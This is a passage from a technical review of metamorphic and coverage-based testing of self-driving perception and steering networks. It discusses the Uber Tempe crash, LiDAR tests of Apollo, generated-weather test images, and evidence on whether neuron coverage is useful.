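On 18 March 2018, eight days after Zhou and Sun's bug report, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhou and Sun open their article with her death and ask whether a car's software could misinterpret LiDAR data and fail to detect a pedestrian. From their tests of Apollo, they conclude that it could, but they acknowledge that they had no access to Uber's system. Liu, Luu and colleagues still mention the eight-day gap in their 2025 paper, *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, although they tested camera-based steering models.

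In November 2019, after Zhou and Sun's article had appeared, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, which describes a different failure. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked her until it happened, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

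Radar first classified Herzberg as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds before impact, the LiDAR system detected her as an unknown object, which it reclassified as a vehicle a second later. The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object several times, then changed to bicycle at 2.6 seconds. After each change, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore treated Herzberg as stationary, or as travelling along the next lane, while she was walking into the path of the car. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, at 1.2 seconds the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely and avoid her.

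Two design decisions made this worse. When the system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor management of safety risks among the contributing factors.

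Uber's system would have passed a test like Zhou and Sun's on these frames, because Herzberg stayed in its set of detected objects. A test for the actual fault would keep an object's recorded positions the same, change only its type for one frame, and check that the predicted path does not suddenly become that of a stationary object. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

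### Later tests of LiDAR and of Apollo

The most detailed later results for Apollo's LiDAR network are in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, published by Pham and colleagues in 2025. They used KITTI, a public dataset recorded with the same type of LiDAR unit as Zhou and Sun's data. Its obstacles are labelled, so the testers know which ones are real, and this removes one of the main weaknesses of the earlier experiment. Their relation is that errors within a sensor's normal accuracy, or a change in an obstacle's colour, should not change what the software detects.

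The team altered 3,769 frames in 15 ways, including moving points by no more than 2 centimetres. Sensor makers state accuracies of 2 to 10 centimetres, so these shifts are at the low end of real sensor error. The team counted an obstacle as detected if Apollo's box overlapped the labelled box enough.

| Change to the points | Change in the number of obstacles Apollo detected |
|---|---|
| Move points throughout the frame by up to 2 cm | 6.4% to 6.8% |
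| Move points on the obstacles by up to 2 cm | 3.8% to 4.1% |
| Remove 60% of the points on each obstacle | 20.1% |
| Add 67% more points to each obstacle | 4.1% |

The third row imitates repainting a white object black, which makes it reflect less laser light. Repainting doesn't change what the object is, so the right answer should not change. But a distant obstacle may have only a handful of points, and removing most of them can leave too little information for any detector, so some of the 20.1% may be unavoidable.

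The smaller differences could again partly reflect variation between repeat runs. Moving points on the obstacles in one of the three random patterns had no effect on PointPillar or two other detectors, but it produced a 3.9% difference for Apollo. Apollo may simply be more sensitive to the change. Comparing two runs on identical frames would show how much of the difference appears without it.

Apollo detected 9,777 of nearly 20,000 labelled obstacles before the team changed anything. A box that fits the label loosely counts as a miss, so Apollo may have noticed some of the others. An invariance test without labels would not reveal the obstacles that Apollo misses every time.

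Pham and colleagues cite a sensor manual for a rate of one false point in 10,000. In a frame of 100,000 points, that would be about 10 false points, the same as in Zhou and Sun's mildest test. Zhou and Sun's other two series used 10 and 100 times as many. Pham and colleagues' result is not a direct repeat of Zhou and Sun's, because they imitated false points by removing one point in 10,000, whereas a false point would normally be an extra one.

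Other researchers have built tools that generate altered point clouds automatically. *LiRTest*, from 2022, moves and reshapes point clouds and simulates weather, using relations designed for driving systems. *TauLiM*, by Lin, Liu and colleagues, also uses metamorphic relations to create LiDAR test data. A later tool, MetaLiDAR, used three kinds of transformation to reveal 181,547 inconsistent behaviours in five LiDAR detectors. Like DeepXplore's counts, that total is not a failure rate. *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023) extends the approach to Apollo's cameras, which Zhou and Sun had left for future work.

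Apollo has changed since 2018. *Lidar Perception*, a later page of its documentation, describes a version that detects obstacles with PointPillars instead of the segmentation network. Pham and colleagues tested a publicly available copy of PointPillars (which they call PointPillar) and found that the number of obstacles it detected changed by between 6.0% and 9.6% when they moved points throughout the frame by up to 2 centimetres. Baidu's own version may respond differently. In May 2024, a user reported on Apollo's public issue list that the LiDAR model fails to detect obstacles in fog and rain, conditions that Zhou and Sun's experiment did not cover.

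## Whether the transformed input still shows a real road

Zhou and Sun could add laser points away from the road and be confident that the road had not changed. Weather is harder to add because it affects almost every pixel of a camera image. A tester who adds rain or snow has to show that a camera could record the result and that the road in it still requires the same steering. A simple filter leaves the road in place but may not look like rain, while a program that generates convincing rain may also alter the road.

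### DeepRoad's generated snow and rain

Zhang and colleagues built DeepRoad because they found the weather images in Tian and colleagues' DeepTest unrealistic. The rain was lines drawn over a clear picture, but real rain tends to wet the camera and blur the view. The fog looked like a dimmed copy of the original mixed with smoke. They argue that when a network fails on such an image, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault. Simple filters cannot produce snow, because the road and the trees beside it need different changes.

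DeepRoad uses UNIT, a set of neural networks that translates images from one kind of scene to another. UNIT does not need pairs of pictures of the same place in both kinds of scene, which would be very hard to collect. Zhang and colleagues trained it on sunny frames from Udacity and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain, taken from long YouTube videos.

UNIT has an encoder $E$ and a generator $G$ for each kind of weather. Let 1 stand for sunshine and 2 for snow. The encoder $E_1$ compresses a sunny image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, and $G_1$ can turn $z$ back into a sunny image. The snow networks use the same space of numbers, known as a shared latent space, in which a sunny and a snowy picture of one scene should have the same $z$. To add snow, UNIT encodes the image with the sunny encoder and decodes it with the snow generator:

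$$t(x) = G_2(E_1(x)).$$

Training combines three objectives. First, encoding and decoding an image within one kind of weather should return the same image. Second, the generated snow should fool a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real snow frames. Third, translating a sunny image to snow and back should recover the original:

$$G_1(E_2(G_2(E_1(x)))) \approx x.$$

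The cycle-consistency loss measures how far the reverse translation is from the original image. If a car disappeared in the snowy version and left no trace, the reverse translation could not restore it, so the loss would rise.

Zhang and colleagues then ran three steering networks from the Udacity competition on each frame and its translated copy. They counted the frames on which the two predicted angles differed by more than a fixed bound. The bound is the same for every network, whereas DeepTest allowed more tolerance for less accurate networks.

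| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The paper does not state how many frames each count comes from. The two Udacity drives have 15,212 and 5,614 frames, so Autumn's snow count must include frames from the longer one.

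Autumn's rain count is 5,279 at every bound, which is odd because it means that whenever its angle changed by more than 10 degrees, it changed by more than 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is the test itself. Autumn's input is optical flow, the apparent motion between successive frames, but UNIT translates each frame separately. If the generated road texture differs from one frame to the next, the optical flow will include motion that did not come from the car, and Autumn's count may partly reflect that flicker.

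Zhang and colleagues write that the generated scenes can hardly be distinguished from genuine ones, but they support this only with examples printed beside frames from the videos and did not test it with viewers. The snow video's title gives the time as 7 am on a January day, and one of the generated snow scenes has a dark sky and light in front of the car. UNIT may have learned early-morning light along with snow, in which case some of the failures attributed to snow are failures in poor light.

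### A generator can change the right answer

UNIT's training objectives never directly compare the shape of the road before and after translation. Suppose the snow generator mirrored every scene and the snow encoder reversed the mirroring. Encoding and decoding a snowy picture would still return it unchanged, a mirrored snowy road would still look like a snowy road to the discriminator, and translating a picture to snow and back would still recover the original. The model would satisfy all three objectives while turning every left-hand bend into a right-hand one. The design of the networks makes a complete flip unlikely, but the objectives alone do not rule it out.

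Smaller changes are more plausible. If the snow video contains few lorries, removing a lorry from a sunny frame makes the result look more like the video, which lowers the generator's adversarial loss. The cycle-consistency loss penalises the removal, so the outcome depends on how training balances the two losses. A generator could also shift a lane marking by a few pixels without much effect on either loss.

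When that happens, a test can blame the model for the generator's mistake. Suppose the right angle is $y$ for the original frame and $y'$ for the generated one. The gap between the model's outputs then satisfies

$$|f(x) - f(t(x))| \;\le\; |f(x) - y| + |f(t(x)) - y'| + |y - y'|.$$

If the generator changes the correct steering angle from $y$ to $y'$, a violation at tolerance $\varepsilon$ proves only that at least one of the model's two errors exceeds $(\varepsilon - |y - y'|)/2$. With a tolerance of 10 degrees and a true change of 6, this bound is 2 degrees, compared with 5 if the correct angle had stayed the same. If the generator changes the correct angle by 10 degrees or more, the violation proves nothing about the model.

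A control run can show whether the generator changes the model's output even when the weather stays the same. The tester encodes a sunny frame, decodes it as a sunny frame, and compares the model's output on this copy with its output on the original. Any large difference comes from the processing. DeepRoad's published results include no such comparison.

### Diffusion models and a check on the road's shape

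Later studies use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears, usually guided by a text description. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of using them to change the scenery in a driving simulator.

1. In instruction-editing, the model receives the whole image and a command such as "change season to autumn".
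2. In inpainting, the simulator supplies a mask of the road, and the model repaints everything outside it.
3. In inpainting with refinement, a second model reworks the whole inpainted image so that the parts fit together. A map of the edges in the original image guides it.

Each method damaged the road in a different way, so Baresi and colleagues added an automatic check. A segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class, marks the road in both the original and the altered image. The check scores the similarity of the two road shapes from 0 to 1 and rejects the altered image if the score is below 0.9. They chose this threshold using 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns.

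A study tested whether the check agrees with people by showing participants 108 pairs of images and asking whether the road had the same shape and direction in both. The check had accepted half of the pairs and rejected the other half. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

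Baresi and colleagues give the error as 3%, which is 3 of all 87 pairs. A tester who uses only accepted images needs to know what share of those show a different road, which is 3 of 51, or about 6% (95% confidence interval 2% to 16%). This figure leaves out the 21 pairs on which people did not agree, though the check had already rejected 18 of them.

The check also misses lane markings that move within the road, because its masks label each pixel only as road or background and the score stays the same. Plain inpainting avoids this problem by keeping the original road pixels. But it also keeps their lighting, so a scene repainted as night can have a road that still looks as it did by day.

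The researchers ran four steering networks through nine kinds of altered scenery in the simulator and counted collisions and lane departures. The table shows total failures across all four networks.

| Method | Images the check rejected | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | About 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | Under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

Instruction-editing produced over two thirds of the 600 failures, although each method had the same number of runs. Human raters also found its images the least realistic, and those from inpainting with refinement the most realistic. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic images may have misled the networks. They also found that these images were further from the training data. Both could explain the failures, but either way the number of failures depends heavily on the generator. If a team chose the generator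 that produced the most failures, those failures would be the hardest to interpret.

The same method works with several cameras and more complex scenes. For a city simulator, Baresi and colleagues extended the check to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, and required each class to pass separately. The tested system also used LiDAR, whose data they left unaltered. This keeps object positions consistent between the sensors, but real fog would affect the LiDAR readings too, so the test gives the system cleaner data than a foggy road would.

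### Snow, narrower lanes and added pedestrians

Even if a generated image shows snow perfectly, the original steering label may no longer be correct. Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain because reduced grip can require different steering on the same road. However, their list of 52 conditions includes "winter", which a generator may well render as snow.

In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) tested a digital twin (a virtual copy of a system and its surroundings) of a self-driving car in the Udacity simulator. They altered its camera images with a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion XL, and required the car's output to stay within a tolerance under three changes: a slightly different background, snow that partly hides the road, and a narrower lane with the same direction. They set the model to make fairly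 weak changes and told it to avoid "distorted" and "unrealistic" content. Their procedure includes a step that validates each image, but they do not report how often the lane kept its position.

They used violations to predict crashes in recorded simulator drives. The snow relation gave a warning before 141 of 196 crashes, compared with 44 for DeepRoad. They also report that 66% of the snow relation's warnings were correct, against 15% of DeepRoad's, but this comparison is misleading because the snow relation was tested on far fewer cases without a crash. It raised 72 false alarms in 480 such cases (15%), while DeepRoad raised 250 in 3,901 (6.4%). At the same 15% rate, the snow relation would raise about 585 false alarms in 3,901 cases, and only 19% of its warnings would be correct. It still detected far more of the crashes, but predicting crashes does not show that the generated images kept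 their labels.

AutoMT, the system by Liang and colleagues that derives relations from traffic rules, has to produce a wider range of images because its rules require changes such as adding a red light, a school bus or a group of pedestrians. One image editor inserts objects into a selected part of a real frame, and another changes the weather across the whole frame. A video generator trained on driving footage then turns the edited frame into a short clip.

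A test case is valid only if it passes three automatic checks. The first uses a language model that can read images to check that the road type is still the same. The second tests whether the relation contradicts itself, and the third tests whether the requested change appears in the image. Only 40.7% of the cases based on German data and 47.9% of those based on Californian data passed all three. The main problem was the editing, since the requested change appeared in only about half of the cases. The road type stayed the same in about 98%.

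A road-type check is much coarser than a comparison of road shapes. An intersection is still an intersection if its lanes shift or a parked car disappears. In one example, the editor added pedestrians but removed some trees to make room. Liang and colleagues consider this harmless because the trees do not affect the test, but the editor could also remove something that does.

The drivers who judged AutoMT's test results also rated the realism of the 118 altered clips, all of which had passed the checks. The average rating was 3.61 out of 5, and 64.5% of the cases scored above neutral. Some drivers complained of blurred, unnaturally smooth footage. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the video generator and acknowledge that its flaws could affect the measured violations. Generating a second clip from the unedited frame would help separate the effect of an added pedestrian from that of the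 generator.

### How often generated test inputs are invalid

The most direct measurements of this problem come from image classification. For *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022), 220 people labeled images from five test generators. An input counts as valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. It need not look realistic, since an edited photograph of a dog can look very strange and still clearly show a dog. It also need not keep its original label, so a picture of a 5 that turns into a clear picture of a 3 is still a valid digit.

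The results below cover three of the generators on handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. DeepXplore (modified to test a single network) and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad alters the internal numbers a generative model uses to build an image. The "label kept" columns give the share of valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
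|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |

Sinvad's images of house numbers show the danger of judging a generator by how convincing its images are. People recognised 90% of the images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. The classifier's answer differed from the original label in every case, so a tester would have counted every image as an error, even though the label was no longer right for most of them.

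These percentages should not be applied directly to road images. The study used only images that a classifier had not given the expected label, and a search for such images also finds ones whose correct label has changed. Images made by applying a fixed change, without a search, would probably keep their correct labels more often. The digit tasks also used seeds from only one class, the digit 5.

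Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, which accept an image if it resembles the classifier's training data. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, because a 5 that has become a 1 still looks like a house number. One of the validators agreed with people on only 11% of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, mostly because it rejected digits that people could read. Such a validator could accept a convincing road that bends the wrong way and reject an unusual road that people would recognize. A driving test also needs a comparison with the seed image, such as the road-shape check used by Baresi and colleagues.

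### Using human vision to set the range

A tester also has to decide how strong a transformation may be. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose basing the limit on human decisions. Under their proposal, a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the model's either.

They needed a measure of change that works for blur, noise and brightness alike. The same increase in brightness can make a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to read, so the setting of the filter is not enough. They used a published measure of image quality, visual information fidelity (VIF), which compares an altered image with the original. Their measure of visual change is

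$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}(x, t(x)),$$

or zero if people could not see the change or if it improved the image. A value near 1 means that little of the original visual information remains.

In experiments, about 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one contained a car. No participant saw two versions of the same image. Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by $\Delta_v$ and used a statistical test to find where people's performance fell significantly. They calculated one limit for accuracy and another for whether people gave the same answer as on the original image.

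| Change | Limit for accuracy | Limit for keeping the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For contrast, people began to change their answers long before their overall accuracy fell, so an invariance test should use the lower limit.

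One of their examples shows how the requirement works in practice. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise within the human limit. The standard error was 0.61 points, so the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval was

$$0.45 + 1.645 \times 0.61 \approx 1.45 \text{ points}.$$

ResNet50 failed because the interval did not rule out a loss. The data do not prove that noise made it worse, but requiring evidence that it did not is reasonable for a safety test.

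The limits cannot be reused for steering, because they apply to recognising cars in one collection of photographs. Even for the same task, they change with the images. On a second collection with much lower resolution, the accuracy limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. The limit also depends on the number of participants, since a larger group makes a smaller drop statistically significant. For a steering test, people would have to choose a direction or mark the lane in road images, with as much time as a driver would have. The tester could then set the range by how far their answers moved, in degrees or centimetres.

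An image can also meet a limit based on human vision and still be unrealistic. For example, a person may easily follow the lane through drawn lines of rain that no camera would record.

### Do synthetic and real bad weather give the same results?

The most useful check on synthetic weather is to test the same models in real weather, but suitable data are hard to find. A 2021 survey, *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, reports that driving datasets cover rain adequately but fog and snow much less well. Fog rarely lasts long enough to record easily, so fog data often come from test facilities or simulators.

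In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of synthetic and real corruptions on segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from ordinary weather. They scored each model on Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, then on ACDC, which contains real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. A high correlation between the two sets of scores means that models that do well on the synthetic images also tend to do well on the real ones.

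| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, and that researchers do not need to collect real images of these conditions. Their fog results are evidence against the second claim. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation between models that a straight-line fit accounts for, is about 75% for snow but only 12% for fog. Synthetic frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The poor match between brightness and night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

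The paper lists only 26 combinations of network designs for Cityscapes. If each is one independent data point, the 95% interval is about −0.04 to 0.65 for the fog correlation and 0.72 to 0.94 for the snow correlation. Many of the models are closely related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A correlation compares the models' overall scores, so even a high one would not validate an invariance test. It could be perfect even if every model failed twice as often in real snow as in synthetic snow, and it does not show whether a model fails on the same stretches of road in both. The study supports using synthetic snow to rank segmentation models, but gives little support for using synthetic fog. The large differences that Tian and colleagues found between steering networks in Photoshop fog therefore need to be confirmed in real fog, especially since they come from a different filter and task.

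*A-BDD* (2024) uses a classifier trained to recognise fog, rain, snow and sun. The classifier labelled 46% of the lowest-intensity synthetic rain images as fog and only about 10% as rain. At higher intensities, it labelled over 91% as fog. The synthetic rain may still be realistic, because the classifier often has trouble telling fog from rain, and another measure placed the low-intensity images closer to real rain. But if a tester reports a failure "in rain", that failure may depend on lost contrast, which also occurs in fog.

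Some tests do not need realistic images. *Worsening Perception* (2021) reports that simple image effects can reproduce the performance loss that bad weather causes in a perception system, with only one setting to adjust for each kind of weather. These effects are useful for testing the parts of a car that receive the perception system's output, since those parts must handle its mistakes whatever the cause. They are less useful for testing the perception system itself, because the tester must already know how much performance it loses in real weather to choose the setting. Matching the average loss also does not ensure that the system makes the same mistakes in the same places.

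## Choosing test inputs and reading a violation rate

Even when transformations keep the road intact and produce images like those a camera would record, a team cannot test every frame at every strength of fog. It has to choose which frames and strengths to test, and the meaning of a violation count depends on how it chose them.

### Random sampling, worst-case search and coverage

The simplest method is random sampling. The team draws seed frames from the set $S$ and transformations from the set $T$, with probabilities fixed before it looks at any results. The share of pairs that violate the relation then estimates the chance of a violation under those probabilities. If 1,000 independent pairs produce no violation, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would produce at least one violation 95% of the time. In general, $N$ pairs without a violation put an upper limit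 of about $3/N$ on the rate, so showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such pairs. The estimate also depends on the chosen probabilities, so a team that draws light and dense fog equally often learns little about the violation rate in a region where dense fog is rare.

In a worst-case search, testers look for the transformation that most degrades the model's output on each seed, either by following gradients or by trying many settings. Suppose one brightness level in 50 makes a network fail on a frame. A single random draw has a 2% chance of hitting that level, while a search through all 50 will find it. Like DeepXplore's counts, though, the number of failures found this way is not a failure rate.

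Coverage-guided search keeps a follow-up input if it triggers internal activity in the network that no earlier test triggered. The method is based on code coverage in software testing, which is the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run. Coverage-guided search doesn't give a failure rate, because it selects inputs by their effect on the network.

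### Neuron coverage on a three-unit network

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage as the counterpart of code coverage for neural networks. For a set of test inputs $X$, a network with units $N$ and a threshold $\theta$, it is

$$\text{NC}(X) = \frac{\bigl|\{\,n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > \theta \text{ for at least one } x \in X\,\}\bigr|}{|N|}.$$

The formula printed in their paper has "for all $x$" instead of "for at least one". This must be a mistake, because with "for all", adding test inputs could never raise coverage. Their text and experiments use the version above.

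A toy steering network shows what the number measures. It receives the brightness of the left half of an image, $a$, and of the right half, $b$, and should steer towards the brighter half. It has three hidden units,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a-b), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, b-a), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\, a+b-1),$$

and its output is $h_1 - h_2 - 2h_3$, where a positive number means left. The last term is a fault, since overall brightness should not affect the steering.

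| Image | $(a, b)$ | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | Output | Coverage so far, $\theta = 0$ | Coverage so far, $\theta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.4 (left) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | (0.2, 0.6) | 0, 0.4, 0 | −0.4 (right) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| C | (0.5, 0.6) | 0, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.3 (right) | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| A, brighter by 0.3 | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.4, 0, 0.4 | −0.4 (right) | 3/3 | 3/3 |

In this example, the threshold determines whether coverage helps to find the fault. With a threshold of 0, images A, B and C together reach full coverage, and the network steers correctly on all three. The brighter copy of A makes the network turn the wrong way, but a coverage-guided search would discard the copy because it activates no new unit. With a threshold of 0.3, the search would keep the copy because it is the first image to activate $h_3$.

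In real networks, some layers produce much larger numbers than others, so Pei and colleagues rescale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold. The strongest unit in each layer then scores 1, even if the image is completely black, unless every unit in that layer gives the same output.

### The early evidence for it

Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with code coverage by running ten random test inputs (images, PDF files or Android apps, depending on the task) through each of their fifteen networks. The inputs ran every line of the Python code, but at a threshold of 0.75 they activated at most 34% of a network's units, and between 2.5% and 3.9% in the driving networks. This shows that code coverage is useless for a neural network, which runs the same code whatever the input. It is much weaker evidence that neuron coverage is useful, because any quantity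 that varies from input to input would have looked better than code coverage here.

Another experiment used a digit classifier with 268 units. A typical image activated about 84 of them. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active units, and two images of different digits shared 46. Activity inside the network therefore reflects what the image shows, at least for digits.

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 digit images with and without the coverage term in its objective. The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point but lowered the number of disagreements found, from 871 to 776 in the first of three runs. They consider this worthwhile because the inputs became more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average distance between each new image and its seed. Under the lighting constraint used here, a larger distance means only a larger change in brightness,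 not that the new images differ more from one another.

Full coverage was also easy to reach. Pei and colleagues reached it for the driving networks with 12 seed images in about 12 seconds, after excluding the fully connected layers, where some units are very hard to activate. A dozen scenes are too few to test a steering network well, even if they achieve full coverage.

### DeepTest's greedy search

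In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues used neuron coverage, with a threshold of 0.2, to decide which combinations of image changes to try.

1. Put the seed images on a stack and take the top one.
2. Pick two changes, such as a rotation and a blur, and a random strength for each. If some changes have already raised coverage for this image, take the first of the two from that list. Otherwise pick both at random.
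3. Apply both changes and run the network on the result.
4. If the new image activates a unit that no earlier image had activated, save it as a test, put it on the stack and add both changes to the list.
5. If not, count a failed attempt. After a fixed number of failures, go on to the image now on top of the stack.

The search ends when the stack is empty. It is greedy because it accepts every immediate gain in coverage and never reverses a choice.

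A saved image returns to the stack as a new starting point, so changes accumulate, and no step checks whether a driver could still steer by the result. Selecting for coverage may even favor excessive changes, because an image unlike any real road can readily activate units that images of real roads don't.

The guided search raised coverage. The table shows the share of units activated by 100 seed images, by 7,000 copies of them with one change each, and by the guided search from the same seeds. Rambo has three sub-networks.

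| Network | Seeds | Single changes | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (image part) | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The number of active units roughly doubled for Chauffeur and Epoch and more than doubled for Rambo's second part. It rose by 47% in Rambo's first part and hardly at all in the third, where nearly all units were already active. The guided search also needed far fewer images than applying the changes one at a time.

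Tian and colleagues argue that coverage tracks the diversity of a network's behaviour, citing correlations between each image's coverage and the steering angle. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Epoch, −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three are statistically significant, but even a very weak correlation is significant with enough images. The steering angle is positive for left and negative for right, so Epoch's 0.78 means that more units are active when it steers further left, which has no clear connection with finding errors.

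Tian and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether coverage guidance finds more errors, which would have compared the guided search with random pairs of changes using the same number of images. For Rambo, most of the guided search's images violated the relation being tested, but combining two strong changes might cause that even without coverage guidance.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

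In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the largest test to include driving networks. They built 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for six image classifiers and two versions of the DAVE-2 steering network. They started with two standard attacks that search for small pixel changes that make a model fail. They then added a term that raises coverage by spreading activity more evenly across a layer, and varied its weight. They sorted steering angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees so that a predicted angle could count as right or wrong.

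Eight models, two attacks and four thresholds give 64 combinations. Only 2 of them showed a strong positive correlation (above 0.7) between coverage and the share of images on which the model failed, and both came from the same digit network under the same attack. The correlation was negative in 33 combinations and undefined in 8. For the standard DAVE-2 network it ranged from −0.45 to 0.30 and was negative in six of eight cases. Test suites with higher coverage also tended to score as less natural on two automatic measures, and they often skewed the model's outputs towards a few answers.

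Some of this result follows from the way the suites were made, because the algorithm had to balance the attack against the coverage term. The average attack success rate fell from 65% with no coverage term to 35% at the highest weight, and many other added goals would probably have weakened the attack too. The study is good evidence against generating tests to maximize coverage. It does not establish whether, of two ordinary sets of foggy road images, the one with higher coverage would reveal fewer faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim a lack of correlation and do not call the measure useless.

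Their figures also show that coverage depends heavily on the threshold and on how units are counted. On unaltered images, the coverage of DAVE-2 was 78% at a threshold of 0 and 0.7% at a threshold of 0.75. They count 82,669 units in the network, while Pei and colleagues count 1,560. The counts probably differ because a convolutional layer slides each filter across the whole image, and a tester can count either the filter or every position it visits. Readers need to know both choices to interpret a coverage percentage.

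Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied the same question by retraining models on images that raised coverage. In ordinary software, more coverage exposes more bugs, and the program improves when developers fix them. To imitate this, the researchers added 250 new images to a model's training data ten times, always choosing those that raised coverage most. After each step, they retrained the model and measured how well it resisted attacks. Across eight models and three sets of small images, coverage rose at every step, but the models did not become steadily more robust. The correlations between the coverage measures and eleven measures of robustness all lay between −0.4 and 0.4.

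Yan and colleagues also explain why the analogy with code might fail. Running a new line of code is a discrete event that exercises new functionality. A unit's output varies continuously, and the meaning may lie in the pattern across a whole layer, so nothing in particular may happen when one unit crosses a threshold. They also found that coverage-guided methods usually make larger and more visible changes to an image than gradient methods do.

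Other work supports this. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) drew the conclusion in its title from experiments on 100 models. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which replicated the study by Yan and colleagues, confirmed that gradient-based testing does better than coverage-driven testing. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the early tests found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that high coverage contributed little. That would fit DeepXplore, whose main objective pushes the networks to disagree whether or not coverage rises.

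### Refined measures and their defenders

One reply is that plain neuron coverage is too crude and a finer measure would do better. In k-multisection coverage, the tester records the range of each unit's output on the training data, divides it into $k$ equal sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach:

$$\text{KMNC} = \frac{\text{number of sections reached, over all units}}{k \times |N|}.$$

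This would fix the toy example. If $h_3$ ranged from 0 to 0.4 in training and $k$ is 2, image C reaches the lower half of the range and the brighter copy of A reaches the upper half, so the search would keep the image that exposes the fault. Boundary coverage instead counts outputs outside the training range. Top-k coverage counts the units that are ever among the $k$ most active in their layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes these and other metrics and provides a tool that computes them. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that identifies the parts of a network that matter most to its behaviour and measures how well a test set exercises them. The paper reports that the measure is useful on several systems and datasets.

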